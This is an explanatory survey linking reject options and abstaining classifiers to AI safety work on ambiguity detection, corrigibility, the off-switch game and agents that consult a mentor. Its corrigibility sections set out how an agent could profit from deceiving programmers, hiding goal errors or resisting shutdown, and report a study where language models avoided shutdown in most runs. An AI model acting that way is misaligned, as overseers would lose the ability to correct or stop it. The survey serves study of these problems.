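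Allowing a few mistakes can help even more. In the parcel example, a machine could answer "no check" for every letter until someone corrected it. The correction would identify the right letter, so the machine would make at most one mistake and never need to abstain. In an example from Li and colleagues, an input belongs to a class only if certain of its yes-or-no features are all present, and the learner has to discover which ones. With 40 features, a learner that guesses "no" when uncertain makes at most 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to abstain on the order of a million times. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a version of the agreement rule that permits a set number of mistakes, and calls KWIK's ban on them "somewhat extreme". But the relaxed version needs to receive the true answer even when it hasn't asked, and it is no use where one mistake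 would be a disaster.

The rule can work on real data if the hypotheses have enough structure. In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) trained a program to translate questions about US geography into database queries. Their hypotheses assume that each word contributes a fixed set of terms to the query. Given translations of "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa", the program can translate "area of Ohio" by taking the first, subtracting the second and adding the third. Every hypothesis that fits the examples gives the same result. There are infinitely many such hypotheses, but the program needs to compare only two, chosen with enough randomness, because if those two agree on an input, then with probability 1 they all do.

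Khani and colleagues trained the program on 600 questions and tested it on 280. It produced complete queries for 59 percent of the test questions, and all of them were correct. The best existing system had 91.1 percent precision and recall, so it answered far more questions correctly but didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Khani and colleagues suggested using their program as a first filter and passing the remaining questions to people. Their guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the questions, but it didn't strictly apply to this test, because real questions violate the assumption about words. Without the guarantee, zero errors in about 165 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.8 percent.

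### Several discoveries from one source

Rivest and Sloan credited the idea of keeping every viable hypothesis to Tom Mitchell, who introduced it in 1977 as "version spaces". They did not cite Chow. Li and colleagues acknowledged that other kinds of learner could decline to answer, but they did not cite Rivest and Sloan, Mitchell, or Chow. They did use the term "version space", which is unusual enough to suggest that they had encountered Mitchell's idea, perhaps in a textbook.

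El-Yaniv and Wiener cited Mitchell and both of Chow's papers, but not Rivest and Sloan or KWIK. They wrote that perfect learning "was never considered", although Rivest and Sloan had considered it 22 years earlier. Chow's error-free machine was even older, but it did not learn from examples. Khani and colleagues cited Mitchell and Chow's 1970 paper, but none of the three earlier versions of the agreement rule.

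These look more like independent rediscoveries than uncredited borrowing. Once a program keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, checking whether they agree is an easy next step, and each group did so for a different purpose. The papers share Mitchell's term "version space", but they have no odd notation or repeated mistake in common that would suggest copying. It's harder to be sure about El-Yaniv and Wiener, who worked in the same field as Rivest and Sloan and could easily have come across their model, though few people were studying it by then.

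Later papers connected these lines of work. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) lists work on both KWIK and selective classification in its references. Hopkins and colleagues described Rivest and Sloan's model as a formal version of Chow's idea, a connection Rivest and Sloan had not made. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) explains that Rivest and Sloan's model, perfect selective classification and "confident learning" are all the same framework.

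### When the right hypothesis is missing

All these guarantees fail if the true hypothesis is not on the list. Suppose that parcels marked B and parcels marked E both need a customs check, but the machine still assumes that only one letter does. When a parcel marked B arrives, the machine asks the clerk, whose answer removes every hypothesis except B. With only one hypothesis left, there can be no disagreement, so the machine never asks again and lets every E parcel through. Without further answers from the clerk, it cannot discover the mistake.

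One wrong answer from the clerk can do the same damage by removing the true hypothesis. Khani and colleagues assumed a limit on the number of wrong labels and kept every hypothesis that contradicted no more labels than that. In the parcel example, if the clerk may be wrong once, the machine should drop a hypothesis only after two contradictions. It may then have to ask up to 15 times instead of seven, because each of the seven false hypotheses can be contradicted twice and the true one once.

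The problem is harder when the true hypothesis is missing from the set. Li and colleagues still required a limit on "I don't know" outputs in that case, but they did not require the answers to be accurate. They left adapting KWIK to this situation as an open problem. István Szita and Csaba Szepesvári took it up in 2011 with "agnostic" KWIK learning, which handles some cases where no hypothesis is exactly right. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, points out a severe limitation. Even when the hypotheses are simple linear formulas, the number of questions may grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. If it doubled with each dimension, a problem with 30 dimensions could require over a billion questions.

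*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) gives a weaker guarantee. Under certain conditions, a learner that may abstain can match the performance of the best hypothesis on its list, and it abstains on a smaller share of inputs as examples accumulate. Its error rate need not be zero, because the best hypothesis may itself make mistakes. The exact method is generally too slow to run, so Wiener and El-Yaniv approximated it.

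### Tanks, sunshine and ambiguity identification

The agreement rule entered AI safety as a possible answer to a problem that MIRI researchers named "inductive ambiguity identification" in a 2014 research agenda. A system has this problem when its training examples fit several concepts and it can't tell which one its designers meant. Taylor and colleagues made it the first of eight research topics in MIRI's 2016 agenda. They argued that AI systems would have to learn human values from examples and recognise when they had too little experience to make a critical decision safely.

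Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus retold in 1992. The US Army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. The researchers then find that all the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network has learned to recognise the weather. Whether this happened is disputed. Taylor and colleagues call it a parable, and in other versions the network has to find tanks hidden in a forest. They add a similar story that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told them about his laboratory, where a classifier seemed to recognise insects on microscope slides but was actually using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day the slides were prepared.

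The agreement rule would handle the tank problem if both hypotheses were on the list. One would be that the user cares about the type of tank, and the other that the user cares about brightness. Both fit all the training photographs, but they disagree about an American tank on a sunny day, so the machine would ask the user. An ordinary neural network ends its training with a single formula and has no other hypotheses to compare it with. Taylor and colleagues cited studies from 2014 and 2015 in which such networks were badly overconfident.

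They considered several alternatives. A Bayesian classifier, which assigns probabilities to its possible settings, could become uncertain about the sunny American tank, but only if its designers had given it a variable for the relevance of light. An active learner, which chooses the examples a person should label, could request a picture of an American tank in sunshine. But the methods available at the time assumed either very simple hypotheses or test cases drawn from a source the learner could already sample.

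Active learners may also choose bad questions. *Reliable prediction*, a page on Arbital, a website where safety researchers explained their ideas, warns that these learners can ask people about "weird" cases that teach them little. For example, a learner that had settled on brightness might show its user a series of grey rectangles to find the exact boundary between bright and dark, and learn nothing about tanks from the answers.

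### Why 95 percent was not enough

Conformal prediction comes with a guarantee and is far easier to use than KWIK. A conformal predictor gives a set of plausible answers rather than a single one, and the designer chooses how often the set must contain the true answer, say 95 percent of the time. A clearly written digit might produce the set {4}, and a doubtful one {4, 9}. A set with more than one member signals ambiguity, so the machine can pass that case to a person.

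Taylor and colleagues judged this insufficient for two reasons. First, the guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. This assumption is only slightly weaker than assuming that all cases come independently from one source, and it fails if the Soviets start disguising their tanks once the classifier is in use. Second, they thought a 95 percent guarantee too weak where a single error could be very harmful. In 10,000 cases, about 500 sets would leave out the true answer. The guarantee also holds only on average, so if 5 percent of the photographs showed Soviet tanks under cloud, the predictor could be wrong about every one of them and still meet its target.

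A designer could demand 99.99 percent instead, but the sets would grow and the machine would refer more cases. KWIK can also fail when the answers are noisy. A 5 percent risk in KWIK is the chance of making at least one inaccurate prediction during the whole run, whereas in conformal prediction it applies to each case.

Taylor and colleagues found KWIK's type of guarantee more suitable but didn't think KWIK was ready for use. Efficient methods existed only for small finite lists of hypotheses and for linear formulas with few dimensions. A system with just 100 on-off settings has about 10³⁰ hypotheses, so a limit of one question per hypothesis is meaningless. They also doubted that a realistic list of hypotheses would include the true one. They proposed looking for versions that work with neural networks, and for learners that abstain when they detect that none of their hypotheses fits the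 world.

Arbital presents the same idea with 100 experts in place of hypotheses. The system answers if all the experts with a good record make nearly the same prediction, and otherwise it asks a human and adjusts the experts' records. The page expresses the same reservation about scaling up. *Ambiguity Detection*, a later post on a safety forum, cites both Li and colleagues and the MIRI agenda but wrongly objects that KWIK assumes independent cases from a fixed source. Taylor and colleagues had listed the absence of this assumption among KWIK's advantages. Safety researchers were borrowing openly from learning theory here, but at least one of them misdescribed it.

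*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda that Dario Amodei and co-authors published in 2016, covers what Taylor and colleagues considered the same challenge, but calls it "robustness to distributional change". It starts from a change in the inputs rather than a list of hypotheses, so it is closer to novelty rejection. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings may be confidently wrong about noisy ones. Amodei and his co-authors wanted a system to detect that it was performing badly, and then act cautiously or ask a person for information. But they noted that it may be unclear what to ask when the output is complex, and that in an emergency there may be no time to wait for the answer.

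## Safety theory: corrigibility and the off-switch game

A KWIK learner outputs "I don't know" because it lacks information, and it has no incentive to avoid that output. Corrigibility concerns a machine that detects that someone wants to stop it but has an incentive to continue. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to design a capable agent without that incentive.

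### A fixed goal and a shutdown button

Suppose engineers build an agent to deliver as many parcels as possible. It can't deliver parcels once someone switches it off, so preventing shutdown raises the number it can expect to deliver. This incentive doesn't depend on a survival instinct, and almost any other goal would also create it. If the engineers meant to count only undamaged parcels but the goal counts all of them, the agent may understand the mistake and still rank its options by total parcels. Letting the engineers correct the goal would lower that total, so the agent has an incentive to hide the mistake from them.

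Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. To make the problem precise, they studied an agent with a shutdown button and set out what its goal should achieve:

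- The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
- It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A simple design gives the agent its normal score if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. But the size of the reward can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the agent expects 10 units from its normal goal and there is an even chance of a press. With a shutdown reward of 2, it expects 6 units. If it could give up 1 unit to deceive the programmers and cut the chance of a press to 10 percent, it would expect 8.2, so it would do better by deceiving them. With a reward of 20, it would expect 15 units by behaving normally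 and 18 by giving up 1 unit to raise the chance of a press to 90 percent. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might then do something alarming to make the programmers press it.

Soares and colleagues argued that an agent penalized for deception would still have a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the penalty didn't cover. They compared adding the penalty to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread, instead of building a cooler toaster.

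### Utility indifference

In the parcel example, a shutdown reward of exactly 10 would remove both incentives, but the right reward changes with the agent's prospects, so it needs continual adjustment. Armstrong (2010) had proposed a way to do this in *Utility indifference*. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very capable AI would seize the detonator first. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to seize the detonator, since doing so could only complicate its plan.

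In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives its normal utility if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives its shutdown utility plus a correction:

correction = (expected normal utility if there is no press) − (expected shutdown utility if there is a press).

The agent calculates both expectations for the first action it is considering. The correction makes the expected total the same with or without a button press, so the agent has no incentive to change the chance of a press. After a press, no later action can change the correction, so the agent maximises its shutdown utility by shutting down.

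This meets only some of the requirements. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machines, and making them halt when someone presses the button takes a little extra work. If the machines failed to halt, the shutdown utility would fall, but the correction would rise by the same amount, so the agent won't do the extra work, however little is needed and however dangerous the machines are.

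The agent can also raise its own expected utility by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad luck. Suppose it will receive 10 units if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5 units. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility without a press would be 10. The correction gives the agent the same expected amount after a press, so it builds the arm. More generally, it acts as if nobody will ever press the button, and as if a plan to press it after bad news could prevent the bad news.

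Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem. The problem with the machines seemed harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a variant called causal indifference, in which the agent plans for both a press and no press but ignores its own influence on which happens. Such an agent would therefore write software that halts the machines, but according to Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, it still has no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

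An indifferent agent has no reason to avoid human intervention or to seek it. Chow's classifier does have a reason to send a doubtful digit to the clerk, because doing so lowers the expected loss. A robot would have a similar reason to consult people only if it gained something from their answers.

### Why a robot might want to ask

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) provided such a reason in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their robot tries to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can take a particular action immediately, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows the action's value, U, but can't simply write down a formula for it that the robot could use. Being switched off has a value of 0.

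| Robot's choice | Human allows the action | Human presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | U | 0 |
| Act immediately | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human in this game allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Deferring then yields U or 0, whichever is larger. If asking is free, the robot's expected values are:

- acting: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- deferring: E[max(U, 0)].

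For any value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Both inequalities still hold after averaging over the robot's beliefs about U, so deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both, because the human would stop a harmful action and allow a useful one.

The proof holds even if the robot is 99.9 percent sure the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value. The human's choice gives the robot information about whether U is positive.

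For example, suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting yields 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. Deferring to the human yields 0.9, because the human blocks the action in the bad case. Deferring therefore adds 0.5, and the robot should defer if the penalty for doing so is less than that.

The result depends on a connection between the human's decision and the value of the action. If the switch worked at random, the value of deferring would be a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, which can't exceed the higher of the two. A robot that treated people's decisions as random would therefore have no reason to consult them.

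### Humans who make mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed the human to choose wrongly with a given probability. In the example, call this probability e. The human allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring yields

0.9(1 − e) − 0.5e = 0.9 − 1.4e.

If the action is good with probability 0.9, deferring to the human is better than acting only if the human's error rate e is below about 0.36. If that probability is 0.99, acting yields 0.94 and deferring yields 0.99 − 1.04e, so the limit falls to about 0.05. A more confident robot therefore benefits from deferring only if the human is more reliable.

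People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this by setting the chance that the human allows an action to 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's utility and β measures how error-prone the human is. When β is 1, the human wrongly blocks the +1 action 27 percent of the time but allows the −5 action only 0.7 percent of the time. If the action is good with probability 0.9, deferring yields about 0.65, which is still better than acting. At probability 0.99, deferring yields 0.72, well below the 0.94 from acting, because harmful actions are now so rare that blocking them doesn't make up for the good actions the human wrongly blocks.

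A robot is sometimes right to ignore a human. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a large red off switch. But a robot that treats competent adults like toddlers is dangerous, and the theorem doesn't ensure that a robot can tell them apart.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer, but more uncertainty than the evidence warranted made it less useful. The loss grew with the number of available actions, because the robot became worse at choosing which one to propose.

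### The same threshold as Chow's

Wängberg and colleagues say that the off-switch game models any situation in which an agent can defer a decision to a human. That includes a postcode-reading machine that can refer a postcode to a clerk, although they don't mention reject options or Chow. The comparison below does not come from any of the papers on the game.

Suppose the action gains g with probability p and loses l with probability 1 − p, the human makes no mistakes, and asking costs c. A robot that already knew the right choice would act in the good case and switch off in the bad one. Compared with that ideal, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)l, switching off has an expected cost of pg, and asking costs c. The robot should ask when c is the smallest of the three, which happens when

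c/g < p < 1 − c/l.

In the example, g is 1 and l is 5. If asking costs 0.1, the robot should switch itself off when p is below 0.1, ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.98, and act without asking when p is above 0.98. If asking costs 0.5, it should ask only when p is between 0.5 and 0.9, and if asking costs more than about 0.83, it should never ask.

If both mistakes are equally bad, so that g and l both equal L, the robot should ask when the larger of p and 1 − p is below (L − c) / L. This is Chow's threshold for an error cost of L, a reject cost of c and a correct cost of zero. The two classes are "this action would help" and "this action would harm", and asking is rejection. When g and l differ, the robot's rule is an instance of the more general rule in Chow's 1957 paper.

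The original theorem is the special case in which asking carries no penalty. The thresholds are then 0 and 1, so the robot asks about every action it isn't certain of. A post office with free and infallible clerks would run its machines the same way. Eric Nalisnick, who also works on training models to hand cases to people, notes in the lecture *The Off-Switch Problem* that a robot that always sees some chance of harm will always wait, which defeats the purpose of automation. The slides don't connect this to reject options.

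Human error has the same effect as a clerk's misreading of digits. It adds e × (pg + (1 − p)l) to the cost of asking, so in the example with p at 0.9, a human who errs a tenth of the time raises that cost by 0.14. Because the added cost varies with p, the boundaries are no longer c/g and 1 − c/l.

Safety researchers have come close to this comparison in work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a robot learns what a human wants and helps to achieve it. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, don't mention Chow, but they argue that a robot must weigh the downside of asking against the value of the information it gets. They give the example of a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up each mug, which would be safe but useless.

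### The 2025 signalling game

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage to the off-switch game in which the robot learns what the human wants. In its example, the human sends the robot a list of preferences between risottos made with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates the human's taste from the list, then makes a new recipe, does nothing or defers to the human. The human may choose wrongly when two recipes are almost equally good.

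They proved that a robot with no uncertainty never gains by deferring to a human who makes such mistakes, though an uncertain robot can gain in some cases. They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences. A robot that used only its best estimate of the human's taste never deferred. Three methods that tracked uncertainty led to broadly similar decisions, so even a rough measure of uncertainty seems far better than none.

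Benavoli and colleagues then add a penalty for messages. An uncertain robot should now defer only if the expected benefit exceeds a threshold, while a certain one never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. They conclude that the certain robot will always disable the off switch. The corresponding result for a classifier is unremarkable, because a machine that is certain of a digit has no reason to pay a clerk to read it. The robot result sounds alarming because they treat any failure to defer as disabling the switch.

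The paper borrows one idea from research on classifiers. When the human can't tell two options apart, the robot's payoff includes a penalty for imprecision, similar to one already used to score classifiers that may give several answers at once.

### Where the likeness ends

Chow's classifier can decide not to consult the clerk, but it can't stop the clerk from intervening. If it confidently reads a 4 as a 9, anyone can still pull the envelope from the tray. In the off-switch game, a single move covers both going ahead without asking and disabling the switch. The difference between the two hardly matters in a game with one decision, but it matters a great deal if the robot will act again. Freedman and Gleave describe a robot that sometimes acts without asking but still shuts down when someone tells it to. It isn't corrigible by the game's strict definition, yet many people would prefer it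 to one that asked constantly. A designer can use Chow's threshold to decide when such a robot should ask, but not to make it obey an order it didn't ask for.

An agent may also be able to influence a human's decision to shut it down, whereas a classifier can't influence the clerk's answer. Carey and Everitt consider a chatbot whose developers trained it to keep people talking. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks to leave, or open a new window after the user closes the old one. They therefore require the agent to obey a shutdown request and to ensure that the human makes one whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. An agent could get around both requirements by making itself indispensable, for example by taking over a power grid that would fail without it. So they also require that shutting it down never be harmful on average. An agent that meets all three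 conditions is, on average, at least as good for the human as a neutral outcome.

Building such an agent is much harder. Two of the conditions refer to what is really good for the human, which the designers could not specify. Carey and Everitt compared utility indifference, causal indifference and the off-switch approach, and found that each needs strong assumptions to produce such an agent.

Finally, a robot can be confidently wrong about its own goal. A classifier can also be overconfident, but its designers have the correct labels and can show that it has misread a digit. Soares and colleagues raised this problem before the off-switch game appeared. They imagined an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Its uncertainty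 about how to carry out the instruction does not extend to the instruction itself, which is mistaken.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, applied a similar objection to the off-switch game. The guarantee requires the robot to have suitable beliefs about what people want and how they behave, and a programming error could affect these beliefs as easily as anything else. For example, suppose the human presses the switch for 5 percent of good actions and fails to press it for 5 percent of bad ones. A robot that starts with a 10 percent chance that its action is bad should raise this to about 68 percent after a press, and stop. A robot that starts at 0.1 percent would raise it only to about 2 percent. It would conclude that the human had probably made a mistake, and would expect to gain about 0.89 by going ahead if it could.

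According to MIRI, Carey wanted systems to obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. Such a shutdown mechanism is closer to an ordinary power switch than to a reject option. Gleave replied in a comment on the 2022 post that any method can fail if engineers implement it wrongly, and that strict corrigibility may be neither attainable nor desirable. But Gleave accepted that a robot might dismiss a person's request for chocolate ice cream as a bias if it were convinced that the person loves vanilla.

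Learning can also remove the incentive to defer, because a robot that has learned everything it can from people no longer gains from asking them. Safety researchers call this "the problem of fully updated deference". It is harmless if the robot has learned correctly, but if its model of people is wrong, more data may only make it more confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a related limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the only source of information about the goal. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

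### More rounds and private information

If the game lasts more than one round, a robot may disobey a shutdown order even when the human is rational and the robot can ask questions without penalty. In an example by Freedman and Gleave, a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the action was bad, but it stays on because it has 99 rounds left to find something better. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", solves the problem. The human can then reject one proposal without ending the game, so an order to shut down shows that none of the other actions is worthwhile either.

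A postal clerk usually sees the same image as the machine, but a person supervising a robot may know less than it does about the situation. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, showed that this can make it best for a robot to act without asking, even when the human is rational. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely:

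| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human should say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the robot asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since old code at worst fails harmlessly. If the robot could tell the human which code it had, the human could always choose correctly, for an average of 2.

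Giving the human more information can make the robot defer less, even though it defers fully if the human knows everything it knows. Garber and colleagues found cases in which this happens, and others in which limited communication has the same effect, although neither lowers the expected payoff. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether robots that would each defer on their own still do so when they work together.

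### Deference without uncertainty

Some recent designs make an agent defer without relying on its uncertainty about human preferences. Nayebi gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact and performing its task. Nayebi weights them so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that the agent is corrigible in a one-round game with private information, and bounds the probability of a violation over many rounds when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly. Such an agent would keep deferring after it became sure what people wanted, whereas the robot in the original game has no incentive to do so if asking has any downside. However, it would also defer when the human is clearly mistaken.

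*The Oversight Game* (2025) treats human attention as limited and studies when an agent should use it. Like Nayebi's work, it doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about what people want. Chow answered a similar question for designers who knew how many rejects their clerks could handle.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has revived the idea of indifference in a different form. His agents have preferences only between outcomes of the same length, so they have no reason to sacrifice anything to run longer. Researchers trained such agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where a button could postpone shutdown. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and chose almost at random between shorter and longer runs.

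Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this wastes opportunities. If the extra time would let the agent collect many more coins, an ordinary agent would press the button every time, while Thornley's would press it only about half the time. The loss has no upper limit, because the prize can be arbitrarily large. Thorstad also doubts that such sacrifices are necessary. Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects better results from staying on will prevent its shutdown. Thorstad replies that the proof leaves out the human's request, and that an emphatic order to stop is evidence that something terrible may happen, which an agent that cares about people should take seriously.

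This is the reasoning of the off-switch game, and it has the same weakness. In the earlier example, pressing the switch convinced the robot that started with 10 percent doubt, but not the one that started with 0.1 percent. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects a catastrophe must show that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly says that its argument about shutdown does not apply to an agent with well-founded uncertainty and a correct model of humans, but that an overconfident agent, or one dealing with an irrational human, has less reason to defer. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely designers are to build such agents.

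Experiments have not settled this. Thorstad discusses a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown completely when the instructions explained exactly how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

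Thorstad considers this weak evidence that models would resist in a catastrophe, because nothing harmful was at stake and the original instructions were unclear. The tests also can't confirm the off-switch theorem, because nobody measured how uncertain the models were about what the researchers wanted.

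## Safety theory: agents that ask a mentor before an irreversible act

A robot that lets people stop it still has to know when to consult them, and it may have to learn this where one wrong action does permanent harm. Between 2019 and 2026, safety researchers studied agents that can ask a trusted supervisor, called a mentor, to choose an action. They proved that such an agent can do about as well as its mentor, and sometimes better, while asking less and less often.

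### Why trial and error fails

Suppose a robot has to cross a gorge by one of two bridges that look the same. One is sound, and the other will collapse and leave the robot at the bottom forever. The robot can test a bridge only by stepping onto it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an abstract version. One action earns a reward of 1 in every round, while the other leads to a "trap", a state that earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions have the opposite effects. No algorithm that starts without knowing which environment it is in can do well in both.

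Most theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards how to act, avoids this problem. Some proofs assume there are no traps, and others return the agent to its starting point after each attempt. A third approach compares the agent only with the best possible performance from its current position. The robot at the bottom of the gorge meets that standard whatever it does, because every action there earns the same reward. Kosoy points out that algorithms with guarantees of these kinds tend to enter every trap they encounter. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved more generally that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any computable environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

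A mentor can show the robot which bridge to take, so the robot never has to test the other one. But the robot still needs a rule for deciding when to ask.

### Asking unless every hypothesis allows the action

Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, gave the agent a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment responds to actions and what the mentor (Kosoy's "advisor") might do. The advisor must be "sane", which means never stepping into a trap and always having at least some minimum probability of taking an action that is best in the long run. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a forum post that preceded the paper, says that an earlier model had a stricter requirement, under which the best action had to be the advisor's most likely choice. An agent that always delegated to a sane advisor might do badly, because where every action is safe, an advisor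 who chose at random would count as sane.

At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis. Before each action, it delegates to the advisor if any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action. At the gorge, one hypothesis is that the left bridge is sound and the other is that the right one is. Each implies that the advisor would avoid one of the bridges, so the agent delegates. When the advisor crosses on the left, the agent eliminates the second hypothesis and can use the left bridge unaided from then on.

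The agent delegates only when its hypotheses differ about what the advisor might do, so each delegation gives it some minimum amount of information on average. Its initial uncertainty is finite, which limits how many times it can delegate. By Kosoy's bounds, if the agent plans 10,000 times as far ahead and nothing else changes, it may make ten times as many delegations in total, but its average shortfall against the best strategy falls to a tenth. Because the comparison is with the best strategy, the agent can eventually outperform its advisor.

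The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the agent has to update the probability of every hypothesis after every round. The agent also drops hypotheses that become very improbable, because they could otherwise keep it asking the mentor. This creates a small chance that it will drop the true hypothesis and walk into a trap.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

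In a complex environment the same situation rarely occurs twice, and designers can't list every possible disaster. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, therefore allowed infinitely many models of the world, in which the next event may depend on everything that has happened so far. Their agent takes the most probable models until they cover a set share of its belief, such as 95 percent, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them. It avoids anything new, so it relies on the mentor to show it strategies it would not have tried.

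To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. It asks if that reward exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin. For example, suppose the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 2, the mentor would earn 0.9 and the agent's worst-case estimate is 0.6. The agent then has a 15 percent chance of asking. If the difference were only 0.02, the chance would be 1 percent. The agent also asks whenever its worst-case estimate is zero.

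Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1, the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and its probability of asking approaches zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, choosing heads gives a reward of 1 and choosing tails gives 0.5. The mentor chooses each with equal probability, but the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

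The safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as a release valve opening at a chemical plant. Suppose a second model of the plant makes the same predictions as the true one until the valve opens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Past data can't rule out the second model, because the valve has always been shut. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it keeps considering that model, so any plan that opens the valve has a worst case of zero, and the agent will choose something else or ask the mentor. Nobody has to tell the agent about the valve in advance, or even know that it is dangerous.

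The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. The probability that it causes such an event is at most the share of belief it ignores divided by the twin's initial probability. If that initial probability is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1 percent means covering 99.999999 percent of the agent's belief. The calculations are practical only for very simple sets of models, and the proofs don't establish how long the agent takes to match the mentor. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) studied a related agent that only imitates a demonstrator, also without restarts.

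### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoided these calculations by using similarity to past situations. In each round their agent sees an input, then either acts or asks a mentor. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through the whole run. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe in each round has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The agent never observes the probabilities for each round and learns only from the mentor's answers.

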